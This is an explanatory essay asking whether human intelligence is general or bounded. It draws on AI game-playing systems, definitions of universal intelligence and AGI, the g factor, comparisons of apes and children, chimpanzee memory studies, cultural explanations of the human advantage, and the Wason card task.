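# Is human intelligence general or bounded, and what does the spread of human abilities show?

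## What does it mean to call an intelligence general?

Psychologists and computer scientists call human intelligence general because people learn to do many things for which evolution gave them no special skill. Honeybees build combs and beavers build dams, both largely by instinct, and neither learns to build what the other builds. People are born unable to build either, but they can study a comb and a dam, work out why each one holds, and learn to design both. They also learn to read music and keep accounts, which nobody did when the human brain took roughly its present form.

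People have long disagreed about how far this capacity reaches. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a paper on how to test machines for intelligence, Chollet (2019) describes two traditions. In one, which he traces to Darwin, the mind is a collection of mechanisms that evolved for particular problems. In the other, which Locke made famous, the mind begins as a blank slate and can turn any experience into knowledge. Chollet thinks both are probably wrong. Everyday evidence is mixed. People design aircraft and prove theorems, but they also lose at chess to programs that run on a phone. Whether such failures count against generality depends on what "general" means, and writers on the subject use the word in several ways.

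### Learning and knowing

*General intelligence* is the capacity to learn and solve problems in many domains for which one has no inborn skill. A *domain* is a family of related tasks, such as navigation, chess or grammar. General intelligence depends on what a mind can learn to do rather than on what it already knows, so a printed encyclopedia has none, despite the many facts it contains.

If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of advanced AI, illustrates the difference in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* with two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises separate routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well be faster on the routes she knows, but what Beth learned carries over to new problems, such as driving to places she has never visited or finding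 a way around rush-hour traffic.

Chollet makes a similar point about machines, using a simple program that stores a table of situations, each paired with a good action. When it meets a new situation, it looks up the most similar one in the table. Given unlimited recordings of play, the program could master any video game. Each extra recording would make it better at that game without improving its ability to learn a different one.

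Real systems can show a milder form of the same weakness. OpenAI Five, a program for the team video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to win within days. The program only played a reduced version of the game, with 16 of its more than 100 characters.

High skill is weak evidence of a wide capacity to learn unless one also knows what went into producing the skill. The inference is safer with people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, presumably with abilities that would also help with other things. To account for what went into a skill, Chollet proposes measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system turns its built-in knowledge and its experience into new skills, over a stated range of tasks.

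### From Deep Blue to a person

Generality comes in degrees. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is near the bottom of the scale. It searched through enormous numbers of possible moves and judged positions by criteria its makers had tuned for chess, so it could not play checkers. As Legg and Hutter observed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), if the rules of chess had changed, Kasparov would still have been a formidable player, but Deep Blue would have been useless until engineers reworked it.

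In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced a successor, AlphaZero, that could learn other games as well. AlphaZero starts with only the rules of a game. It plays against itself, at first with random moves, and uses the results to adjust a neural network that proposes moves and estimates who is winning. The improved network then guides its search in later games. Silver and colleagues applied the same algorithm, with almost the same settings, to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Within 24 hours it played all three at a superhuman level, and it lost none of its 100 match games against Stockfish, a champion chess program.

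Two years later, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a program that learns its own model of what each move leads to, without being given even the rules. It matched AlphaZero at the board games and set a new record across 57 Atari video games. The method does not directly cover games like poker, in which players hide information from one another.

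AlphaZero's learning procedure is broad, but each trained copy is about as narrow as Deep Blue. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, and the one that learned chess cannot play Go. A chess player who takes up Go can still play chess, and can learn to drive in the same year. The researchers also had to specify each game's board, legal moves and definition of a win for AlphaZero, whereas people often have to work out for themselves what the problem is.

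Nobody has a unit for measuring these differences. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that there is no mature formal theory of generality, and that its own account (predicting and steering in a wider range of environments) does not say how to count environments. It is still fairly safe to rank Deep Blue, AlphaZero and a person from least to most general, because each can learn the games of the one before and others too. But this ranking ignores how *well* they learn those games, since no person will ever play chess as well as AlphaZero.

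### Three neighbouring ideas

People often use "general intelligence" for three other concepts, and much of the argument about whether humans are general comes from switching between them.

*Universal intelligence* is the ability to do well across all computable environments, meaning every situation that a computer program could in principle generate. Legg and Hutter, who gave the idea its standard form, score an agent by its expected success across all of these environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. Universal intelligence is an ideal that no physical system reaches. A human defeat at chess shows that people fall short of this ideal, but they can still have general intelligence because it does not require winning at everything.

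*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) counts an AI as artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range and level of its mental skills. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test based on a similar comparison. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition. A machine and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks, and the resulting profile would show what share of the people the machine outperforms on each faculty.

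An intelligence could be general without matching human ability, though the two are easy to confuse because humans are the obvious example of both. Humans have many specialized abilities, such as throwing, running and guessing what other people are up to, in addition to whatever makes them wide-ranging learners. A mind with the same wide-ranging learning but few of these abilities could pick up as many subjects as a person does and still be worse at every one of them.

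The *g factor* is a statistical measure that summarises the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Charles Spearman proposed it in 1904, and psychologists still argue about whether a single mental capacity lies behind it. As Krakauer (2026) stresses in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, it describes correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities. If everyone had identical abilities, test scores would not vary between people and there would be no g factor, yet each person could learn as much as before.

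Chollet compares general intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well tend to swim well too, so a battery of athletic tests would yield a "physical g factor". That would not show that the human body can cope with any environment, such as the surface of Venus. Intelligence tests likewise can't show that people can solve any kind of problem, because test designers include only tasks that people can do.

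Krakauer also ran this analysis on language models. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, compared with 40 to 60% in typical human test batteries. He points out that developers build each model to improve on the last, so early models do badly at everything and late ones do well at everything, which by itself raises the correlations. The higher figure therefore does not show that the models are more general than people. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophical paper, argues that an excellent IQ score does not establish that a machine has broad capacities beyond the test, and that bizarre errors do not on their own rule out outstanding general intelligence.

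### Strong and narrow, general and weak

Breadth and strength are separate, so a system can be strong but narrow. Deep Blue was, and so is AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins better than any scientist could.

For the reverse case, Legg and Hutter describe a very simple learner. It keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten it repeats whatever has worked best in the current situation, and otherwise it acts at random. This learner would exploit some regularity in almost any environment, so it earns a higher universal intelligence score than Deep Blue, which exploits regularities only in chess. It would also be hopeless at chess, because the same position seldom comes up twice. It fails in a toy environment that rewards it for alternating between two actions, because it keeps no record of its own last move.

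The best-known scheme for AI systems, which Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023, grades performance and breadth separately. It rates AlphaGo "virtuoso" in performance and "narrow" in breadth. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to the scheme because its scale for breadth is cruder than its scale for performance. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they set out graded levels of generality as well. Their objection seems right, given how much Deep Blue and MuZero differ in breadth. The meaning of "general" also varies in practice. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, describes AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong, where "general" means able to play three board games.

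### Aids and limits

How capable people look depends heavily on what they are allowed to use. *Unaided ability* is what a person can do with the brain alone, and *aided ability* is what people can do with writing, notation, machines and one another. Adding up a shopping bill in one's head is unaided, and using a phone to do it is aided. The gap between the two can be huge. People have flown faster than a falcon dives and gone deeper than a sperm whale, always inside machines that other people designed.

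Any comparison between people and machines has to specify in advance which tools each may use. Burnell and colleagues note that psychologists usually restrict outside tools, because a memory test doesn't measure memory if the person taking it can look up the answers. They recommend that people and machines at least get the same tools. They also admit that crediting an AI system for its attached software is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when they pick up a calculator.

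Limits also differ in what would remove them. More time, memory or practice would remove a *resource limit*. For example, most people cannot multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads because they lose track of the intermediate results, but they know the method and could do it with pencil and paper.

A *structural limit* comes from how a mind represents things, and more time or memory would not remove it. Colour vision is an everyday example. A phone screen makes yellow by mixing red and green light. This mixture can excite the eye's three types of colour-sensitive cell just as pure yellow light does, so the two look identical however long someone stares. A viewer can tell them apart with a prism, which spreads the mixture into separate bands. This gets around the limit but doesn't remove it, because the original patches still look identical.

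Someone who cannot see that difference can still understand the physics behind it. *Cognitive closure* would be a deeper limit, in which a mind cannot form the concepts needed for a true theory.

### Are humans general?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that human intelligence is not general "in any meaningful way". Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. He is weak compared with a good chess program, and such programs are no longer hard to write. They think he looks brilliant only because other people are so bad at chess. They also suspect that the usual reasoning is circular, because people define generality by the tasks that people do and then conclude that people are general.

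Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have replied that this confuses general with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have finite amounts of all three and so can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems. Both sides can be right because they are answering different questions, one about a brain without resource limits and the other about real brains.

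The set of tasks matters just as much. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, an online essay, points out that people solve many problems when the format suits human learning, but would probably be hopeless at predicting what a randomly chosen, complicated computing machine will do. The table gives rough answers for three sets of tasks.

| Set of tasks | With the brain alone | With tools, writing and other people |
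|---|---|---|
| Things that some person has learned to do | Very broad, though nobody masters more than a small part | Very broad |
| Useful things, including those people do badly, such as protein prediction | Patchy | Broad, because people can build machines for many of them |
| Every problem that a computer program could pose | No | No, in any finite time |

Both sides of the argument use chess as an example, as the middle row shows. Goldfeder and colleagues treat the chess program as proof that human intelligence is narrow. Chollet attributes the intelligence to the engineers who wrote the program, since they could have worked on many other problems instead. People who could never have beaten Kasparov built a machine that did, which supports human generality if aids count and weakens the case for it if they do not.

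The answer matters to AI forecasters because it bears on whether machine progress is likely to stall near human level. It might if human minds were close to the broadest and strongest possible, but there is less reason to expect a stall if they are one point on a long scale, with gaps specific to our species. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, cites Deep Blue and AlphaFold as evidence that machines can surpass the best humans. Both systems are narrow, so they bear on strength much more than on breadth, though the report also describes a clear trend towards general-purpose systems.

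The *human range* is the distance between low and high human performance, either on a task or on a supposed scale of minds. How fast machines would pass people depends on how wide this range is. Morris and colleagues' scheme sets thresholds at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults. If those percentiles are close together on the relevant scale, a machine that reaches the lowest may soon reach the other two.

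## What can humans learn that other animals cannot?

Chimpanzees are the usual comparison for human learning because they are closely related to people. The two species shared an ancestor five to seven million years ago, and their DNA differs by only 1.2%, as the primatologist Matsuzawa notes in *Primate Memory*. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, but it has the same main parts. Yet chimpanzees fish for termites with twigs, while people have landed probes on Mars. Yudkowsky thinks this contrast is much better evidence for general intelligence than any difference between individual people.

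### The argument from the gap

Yudkowsky's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People outdo chimpanzees in a huge variety of domains at once, including shipbuilding, algebra and spaceflight.
2. Evolution did not prepare people for most of these domains. As If Anyone Builds It points out, our distant ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear.
3. The two species' brains are similar, so a separate new ability for every domain is implausible.
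4. People must therefore have some smaller set of abilities, which chimpanzees lack or have in a weaker form, that helps in all of these domains.

To show what a shared ability might look like, Yudkowsky imagines an ancient Greek comparing a ship's captain with a smith. Both jobs involve correcting one's movements from moment to moment and building long plans out of short, practised routines, although they seem to have nothing in common. A brain that was better at these two things would be better at both jobs, even though evolution didn't select for sailing or metalwork. Yudkowsky says the real story must be far more complicated.

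The argument does not establish how many shared abilities there are or what they are. They could include new ways of processing information, improvements to old ones, or more brain tissue. It also does not show that every mind needs the same abilities to do the same things. People may use the same skills for Go and geometry, but AlphaGo mastered Go without being able to do any geometry.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, but the last is less certain than it seems, because one of the shared abilities might be learning from other people. A species that became very good at this would outperform others in every domain, even if its members were no better than before at working things out alone. Psychologists have tried to test this by comparing apes with young children.

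### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) made the largest early comparison of children and apes, in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They reasoned that if people simply have more general intelligence than apes, children should outperform apes by a similar margin on every kind of task. If people are instead specialists in learning from one another, children who haven't started school should outperform apes on social tasks but do only about as well on physical ones.

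The researchers tested 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees with an average age of 10, and 32 orangutans with an average age of six. The apes lived in sanctuaries and care centres. Each participant did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in total. In the physical tasks, they had to track a hidden reward, compare quantities, or work out which tool would do a job. The social tasks included copying a solution, following someone's gaze, and recognising what a person was trying to do.

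| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causes and tools | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Reading gaze and intentions | 65% | 40% | 36% |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans' special strength is in social skills. But much of the social gap between the children and the chimpanzees comes from one task, learning by watching, which makes up a third of the social score even though it involved only three trials. Without it, the children's lead falls from 38 percentage points to about 20, which is still a clear lead.

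Chimpanzees and children tied on the physical tasks overall, but differed greatly on some of them. Chimpanzees were far better at using a stick to pull in a reward (74% against 23%), while children were better at inferring from a noise where a reward was hidden (85% against 61%). Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that people's distinctive ability may therefore be understanding hidden causes in general. That ability would be much broader than a social one, since other people's thoughts would be only one kind of hidden cause.

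The tie is probably only weak evidence against general intelligence, because most of the tasks measured what participants could already do, not how well they could learn. The chimpanzees also had on average four times as many years of experience as the toddlers. A better learner might begin with similar abilities and do better later. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022) describes an experiment in which this seems to happen. Participants had to add water to a narrow tube until a peanut floated to the top. When the tube already held a little water, 24% of chimpanzees succeeded, compared with 17% of four-year-olds, 50% of six-year-olds and 75% of eight-year-olds. The comparison is not quite fair, because the children had a pitcher while the chimpanzees had to carry water in their mouths, and the older children had also had years to learn from adults.

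The physical tasks may also be too coarse to detect differences between species. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons, whose results were largely comparable to the apes'. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reports a similar result for ravens. If monkeys, ravens and chimpanzees all do about equally well, similar scores for chimpanzees and toddlers are weak evidence that their minds are alike.

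The social tasks, by contrast, may exaggerate the difference. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* argues that many such tests rely on human customs like pointing, which children see every day and most apes rarely encounter. Children need about nine months to follow a pointing gesture to something nearby, and almost twice that to follow one to something behind them. An ape that has had less practice may fail for that reason alone. This objection is harder to apply to the copying task, on which the chimpanzees did worst, because it relied much less on human gestures.

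### Ayumu's memory for numbers

One chimpanzee became famous for apparently beating people at a memory test. Inoue and Matsuzawa, in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), taught six chimpanzees to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. They then showed five numerals for a fraction of a second, covered them with white squares, and had the player touch the squares in the right order. The shortest exposure, 210 milliseconds, left no time to look around the screen.

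A young chimpanzee named Ayumu got about 80% of trials right however briefly the numerals appeared. Nine university students did worse as the exposure got shorter, and at 210 milliseconds they scored far below him. Ayumu's mother, Ai, did worse than the average student. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than human adults do. *Working memory* is the small store of information a mind holds and uses from moment to moment.

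But Ayumu had practised, unlike the students, and he did ten test sessions while each student did one. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) gave two people practice, and their accuracy rose to match his. Cook and Wilson (2010) trained two students on five numerals at the slower speed of 650 milliseconds, in 300 blocks of 50 trials. Both students then did better than Ayumu when tested at 210 milliseconds, scoring about 90% according to Read and colleagues.

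Cook and Wilson also replaced the white squares with a patterned image, which interferes with the brief visual trace a picture leaves. The students' scores fell to 77% and 81.5%. They had apparently used this trace for some of their answers, and Ayumu may have done the same. If so, the test partly measures something other than working memory.

The claim about five numerals has therefore not held up, but Ayumu may still be better than people with longer lists. Roberts and Quillinan, in *The Chimp Challenge*, put a version of the game online and recorded about 16,500 trials from around 170 players. Sixty-six players came within five percentage points of Ayumu's score on five numerals. The best player got only 18% of trials right with nine numerals shown for 210 milliseconds, while Ayumu reportedly got about 80% right with eight. Matsuzawa writes that his group let people repeat the test many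 times, and that nobody has matched Ayumu's speed and accuracy with nine numerals. A fair test would give people as many years of practice as Ayumu had, starting in childhood, and nobody seems to have run one.

Even if Ayumu does remember briefly seen numerals better than humans do, that one result does not undermine the argument from the gap. How quickly chimpanzees learn symbols is more relevant to general intelligence. Ai needed 57 daily sessions to learn symbols for eight objects, and two other young chimpanzees in the project needed 83 and 104. Most human toddlers learn words much faster, without formal training.

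### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed several explanations of what changed between apes and people. We can distinguish these explanations by asking what would happen to a healthy child who survived without any contact with human culture.

| Main difference | Expected result for the child |
|---|---|
| More neurons in the cortex | Remembers, plans and invents better than any ape, but has few skills to build on |
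| Reasoning about relations | Still notices analogies and hidden causes |
| Language | Loses much of the human advantage, unless the child can invent a substitute |
| Cumulative culture | Develops few distinctively human skills |

Nobody could ethically run this experiment. The few children found after long isolation had usually suffered abuse as well, so their difficulties do not show which explanation is correct. The evidence for and against each explanation is indirect.

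The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel favours the first explanation. She estimates that the human cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has about 16 billion neurons, compared with roughly six to nine billion in other great apes. An African elephant's brain is much heavier than a person's but has fewer than six billion neurons in its cortex. On this view, a human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. Whales and toddlers complicate this view. Mortensen and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the human figure, but pilot whales have no hands, so it is hard to know what they could do with those neurons. A two-year-old's brain is already more than twice the size of an adult chimpanzee's, yet toddlers did no better overall than chimpanzees on Herrmann and colleagues' physical tasks.

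Extra neurons might help by letting people keep more things in mind. Read and colleagues put the working memory of chimpanzees at about two items, compared with about seven for human adults. Their best evidence comes from Bossou in Guinea, where wild chimpanzees crack nuts by putting them on one stone and hitting them with another. About a quarter never learn, despite watching the others every day. They either hit the nut with a fist or put it on the ground, as if they could manage only two of the three objects. In the Taï forest in Côte d'Ivoire, where fixed tree roots serve as the anvil, all the chimpanzees learn, which fits the idea that memory is the limit. But other estimates of chimpanzee working memory are higher. In SEED Lab's *New study on chimpanzee working memory*, Christoph Völter says that chimpanzees performed like seven-year-old children on a memory task that needed little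 training.

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli argued in *Darwin's Mistake* (2008) that the crucial difference is reasoning about relations. Many animals can learn that two pictures look alike. People can also see that a pair of apples and a pair of shoes share a relation, or that a heart is to blood as a pump is to water, although the things look quite different. This ability would help with mathematics, science and explaining what other people do, and Yudkowsky's argument depends on a shared ability of this kind. The children's success with hidden causes also fits this view. But some chimpanzees, baboons and crows have passed tests that required them to match pairs by whether the two items in each were the same or different. Penn and colleagues reply that animals can pass many such tests by noticing how varied a display looks.

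More recent work suggests that apes reason better than this explanation might imply. In *Chimpanzees Rationally Revise Their Beliefs* (2025), Schleihauf and colleagues gave chimpanzees a clue about which box held food, then a second clue that pointed to another box. The chimpanzees tended to switch when the second clue was stronger and to stay with their first choice when it was weaker. They seemed to be comparing the evidence rather than just reacting to the latest clue, though this is still far from the reasoning that algebra requires.

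Language is an obvious candidate because it lets people combine ideas freely and pass them on. In 2011, Spaepen and colleagues reported on deaf adults in Nicaragua who had grown up without a sign language and used gestures of their own. These adults had jobs and handled money, but could not reliably match the number of objects in a set of more than three. Exact counting apparently depends on having learned number words or signs. However, some people who lose almost all their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic and work out what others believe. Adults can evidently do a lot of thinking without language, though these patients had used language all their lives until the stroke.

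On the cultural explanation, people stand out mainly because they learn from others and add to what they learn. Tomasello (2007) attributes the difference to the ability to learn through other people and work with them, rather than to "more individual brainpower". In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Joseph Henrich describes European explorers who starved in places where the local people lived well. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian interior, partly because they ate a local fern called nardoo without the preparation that makes it safe. Though intelligent and desperate, they could not work out what Aboriginal Australians had learned over many generations.

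*Information-seeking in humans and great apes* (Moore, 2025) discusses a newer version of this idea, Kliesch's hypothesis that human infants attend closely to their caregivers because they are mentally alert long before they can move around. Young chimpanzees can explore for themselves, so they get used to learning alone. If this is right, part of the gap between the two species comes from how they spend their first year, and a small change in the timing of development could have had large effects on what people learn.

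Two kinds of evidence count against a purely cultural account. First, apes have some of the social skills that are supposed to be special to people. Townrow and Krupenye (2025) found that bonobos pointed to hidden food more often when their human partner did not know where it was. Second, social learning seems to go together with individual problem solving. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. Although both groups lived in zoos, the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. Forss and colleagues suggest that evolution in a sociable species improves the ability to learn alone as well as from others. If so, a child without culture might keep more human ability than Herrmann and colleagues expect.

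These explanations are compatible, and the truth is probably a mixture of them. A larger brain could make it easier to reason about relations, for instance, and language makes it much easier to pass on what one person has worked out. But the cultural explanation raises a problem for Yudkowsky's argument that the other explanations do not.

### Individuals or societies?

Yudkowsky compares what chimpanzees can do with what humanity has done collectively. No one person could build a Mars probe from raw materials. Humans had brains of about the modern size for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone wrote down a number, so the brain alone cannot explain spaceflight. Perhaps the gap comes mostly from societies, and an individual human is only modestly cleverer than other apes.

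This objection weakens the most impressive examples. A rocket reflects centuries of aided ability, so no one brain should get all the credit. But the objection does not explain why only people have such societies. Chimpanzees also live in groups for decades and have traditions. Matsuzawa describes how chimpanzees at Bossou crack nuts with stones and scoop algae from ponds with stalks, while those at Gombe in Tanzania have never been seen cracking nuts this way. Young chimpanzees learn by watching patient adults, who do not actively teach them. Even so, no wild animal comes close to building on earlier inventions as people do.

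Dean, Kendal and colleagues tested this in 2012 with a puzzle box that had three stages, each building on the last and giving a better reward. They offered it to groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and three- and four-year-old children. After 30 hours, one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The children showed one another what to do, copied one another and sometimes shared the rewards, while the chimpanzees mostly worked alone.

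Chimpanzees can sometimes learn from others a skill they failed to invent. In 2024 van Leeuwen and colleagues gave a different puzzle to chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia, and none of them solved it in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and 14 others picked up the skill. It is much harder to test whether chimpanzees would improve on such a skill over many generations. A few months is a short trial for a process that took our ancestors a very long time.

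Apes raised among people have had a better chance than most to learn what humans learn, but none has gone on to anything like a human education. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised an infant chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their son for nine months. She learned to respond to many spoken phrases but never to speak. Apes raised this way often do better than other apes on social tests, although *(No) Empathy for the Monkey?*, a review of one of Tomasello's books, notes a dispute about whether their understanding changes or only their behaviour.

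Deaf children in Nicaragua show the reverse case, in which people have human brains but lack part of human culture. Until the late 1970s, most of them grew up apart from one another and had no shared sign language. When new schools brought them together, they combined their home gestures into a common system, and younger children turned it into a full language within a few years. They already had much of human culture, since they lived among people with tools, money and families. But nobody taught them this language, and no group of apes has produced anything similar, even with human teachers.

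Individuals also have to be able to learn what their culture has accumulated. A student who learns calculus from a textbook can use it on problems that aren't in the book, while a chimpanzee in the same classroom would learn very little. If the decisive human ability is learning from others, it still counts as general intelligence, because people can use it in almost any domain. The cultural account is therefore better understood as a proposal about what Yudkowsky's shared abilities are than as a refutation of his argument. It does imply that a single human mind, without anyone to learn from, may be much less powerful than human achievements suggest.

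## Is human flexibility one faculty or many?

People can learn a far wider range of things than chimpanzees can, but this difference does not show whether they do so with one faculty or many. Someone who can cook, haggle and do algebra might be using one general faculty for all three. Or the mind might be a large collection of specialised tools that looks general only because together they cover so many tasks. Psychologists and neuroscientists have looked for evidence in how people reason, how the brain reuses its tissue, and how abilities vary from person to person.

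### Minds made of modules

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the specialised view its best-known form in 1983. A *module*, in his sense, is a mental system that works quickly and automatically on one kind of input. Most importantly, it can't draw on knowledge from the rest of the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) illustrates this with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because their arrowheads point in different directions. The lines still look unequal after the viewer has measured them and knows they are equal.

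Fodor thought that only the systems that feed information into thought, such as vision and speech processing, were modular. He argued that deciding what to believe must be able to draw on anything a person knows, since a detective might solve a murder by remembering something about tides. His theory therefore includes a general reasoner that modules supply with information. Critics doubt that even these input systems are sealed off from the rest of the mind. People who see one flash while hearing two beeps often report two flashes. Some hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari are nearly immune to the Müller-Lyer illusion, so upbringing seems to affect what people see. Fodor could reply that it does so only while the visual system is developing.

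The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby went much further in *Origins of domain specificity* (1994), arguing that evolution should have produced specialised mechanisms for reasoning and decisions too. Natural selection improves solutions to problems that ancestors met again and again. If two problems need different solutions, two specialised mechanisms will usually work better than a single one that has to compromise. Vervet monkeys, for instance, have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. A monkey can escape a leopard by climbing a tree, but should dive into the bushes to escape an eagle, so if it heard one all-purpose alarm it would not know which to do.

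They also argued that a mind with only general mechanisms could not have survived. A general learner needs some measure of success, but what counts as success differs between domains. For example, it is usually a mistake to have sex with a close relative and also a mistake to refuse to help one. Some relevant facts only emerge over many generations, so no individual could learn them from experience. And the number of possible actions grows so fast that a mind with no built-in guidance could never consider them all.

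These are good arguments against a completely blank slate, but they do not show that the mind lacks general mechanisms. Cosmides herself accepts that it surely has some. The meaning of "module" has also broadened. *Modularity in cognition*, a defence of the stronger view, uses the word for any system specialised for some function, whether or not it is sealed off. That makes the view easier to accept but less informative. A system for keeping several facts in mind at once could count as a module in this sense, although it would help with almost everything.

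### Four cards

The most famous evidence for specialised reasoning comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, B, 2 and 5. The rule is that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 2 on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether all four follow the rule?

The answer is A and 5. Most people choose A alone, or A and 2. According to *Tversky and Kahneman’s Cognitive Illusions*, only five of the first 128 students to try the puzzle got it right.

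In another version of the task, a police officer in a bar checks the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 18. Each card shows a customer's drink on one side and age on the other. This version has the same logical structure, but most people find it much easier.

| Letter version | Bar version | Turn it over? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Beer | Yes, because the other side could break the rule |
| B | Coke | No, because the rule is only about A's or beer |
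| 2 | 24 years old | No, because nothing on the other side could break the rule |
| 5 | 16 years old | Yes, because there might be an A or a beer on the other side |

Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, pooled 228 experiments. Among people who gave one of the four usual answers, 19% were right when the rule was abstract, 29% when it concerned everyday facts, such as how people travel to different cities, and 64% when it concerned what people may or must do.

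Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, proposed that people have an evolved mechanism for catching cheats, who take a benefit without meeting the requirement for it. Cooperation would not have lasted if cheats could prosper unnoticed. To make sure that people did not do well just because a rule was familiar, she used rules from invented cultures, such as one that allowed only men with tattooed faces to eat cassava root. In one story, cassava root was a prized food that men had to earn with a tattoo. In another, tattooed men lived in a different place and perhaps ate what was available there. Each experiment had 24 Harvard students. In the first, 75% gave the right answer when a story made the rule a social bargain, compared with 21% when the rule was only a description. In a second experiment, which used private deals instead of social laws, the figures were 71% and 25%.

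She then reversed the social rule to "If a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root". The logical answer was now to check the men with tattoos and the men who were not eating cassava. But 67% of students chose the possible cheats, the men who were eating cassava and the men without tattoos. When the rule was a private deal, 75% chose the possible cheats. Only one of the 48 students in these two experiments gave the logical answer to the social problem, so the rest were not applying formal logic.

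They may not have been using a cheat detector. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak had argued that people learn a broader rule from experience, that some actions require permission. In one of their experiments, 61% of people solved a problem with a bare permission rule ("to take action A, one must first satisfy precondition P") that mentioned no benefit or cheat, while 19% solved a version about letters and numbers. Cosmides objected that only the permission version restated its rule in plainer words. Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues (2011) note that people also do well with rules about physical danger, which do not involve cheating either.

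A more damaging objection is that people may not be reasoning about the rule at all. Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?*, argue that people choose whichever cards seem relevant once they have understood the question. In one of their examples, the prince of an imaginary country boasts that everyone of working age there has a job. The listener immediately thinks of unemployed people, who would prove him wrong. In this version, 70% of participants picked the correct cards. Only 25% did so when the prince said that people over 65 have no job, perhaps because a working pensioner comes to mind less readily. Neither version involves cheating. In another experiment, the rule was that travellers to East Africa must have a cholera vaccination. When participants had to check whether a travel agency's clients had obeyed the rule, 62% picked the correct cards.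 Only 15% picked them when the rule was no longer in force and participants had to check whether misinformed clients had obeyed it anyway.

Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby (2000) replied that if a general and a specialised system can both handle a problem, the specialised one should take over. A chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2010) adds that people become worse at spotting violations of a social bargain when the violation is accidental or brings no benefit. This fits a cheat detector well, but accidental violations may simply seem less relevant.

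Ragni and colleagues count at least 15 theories of the task, and according to some, the usual answer to the abstract version isn't a mistake. *From is to ought, and back* describes Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater's view that people hear "if A, then 2" as a claim about how likely a 2 is, given an A. On this view, turning over the 2 can be a sensible way to gather evidence.

The card experiments are strong evidence that people do not apply one abstract logic to every subject, but weak evidence for a cheat detector in particular. They don't count against specialised mechanisms in general, since Sperber and Girotto's explanation relies on an evolved module for working out what speakers mean. They also don't rule out a general ability. Kaufman and colleagues found that people with higher general test scores also did better on the versions about social bargains and danger. And people can learn the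 principle behind the puzzle and apply it to letters, drinkers and cassava root, which a cheat detector could not do.

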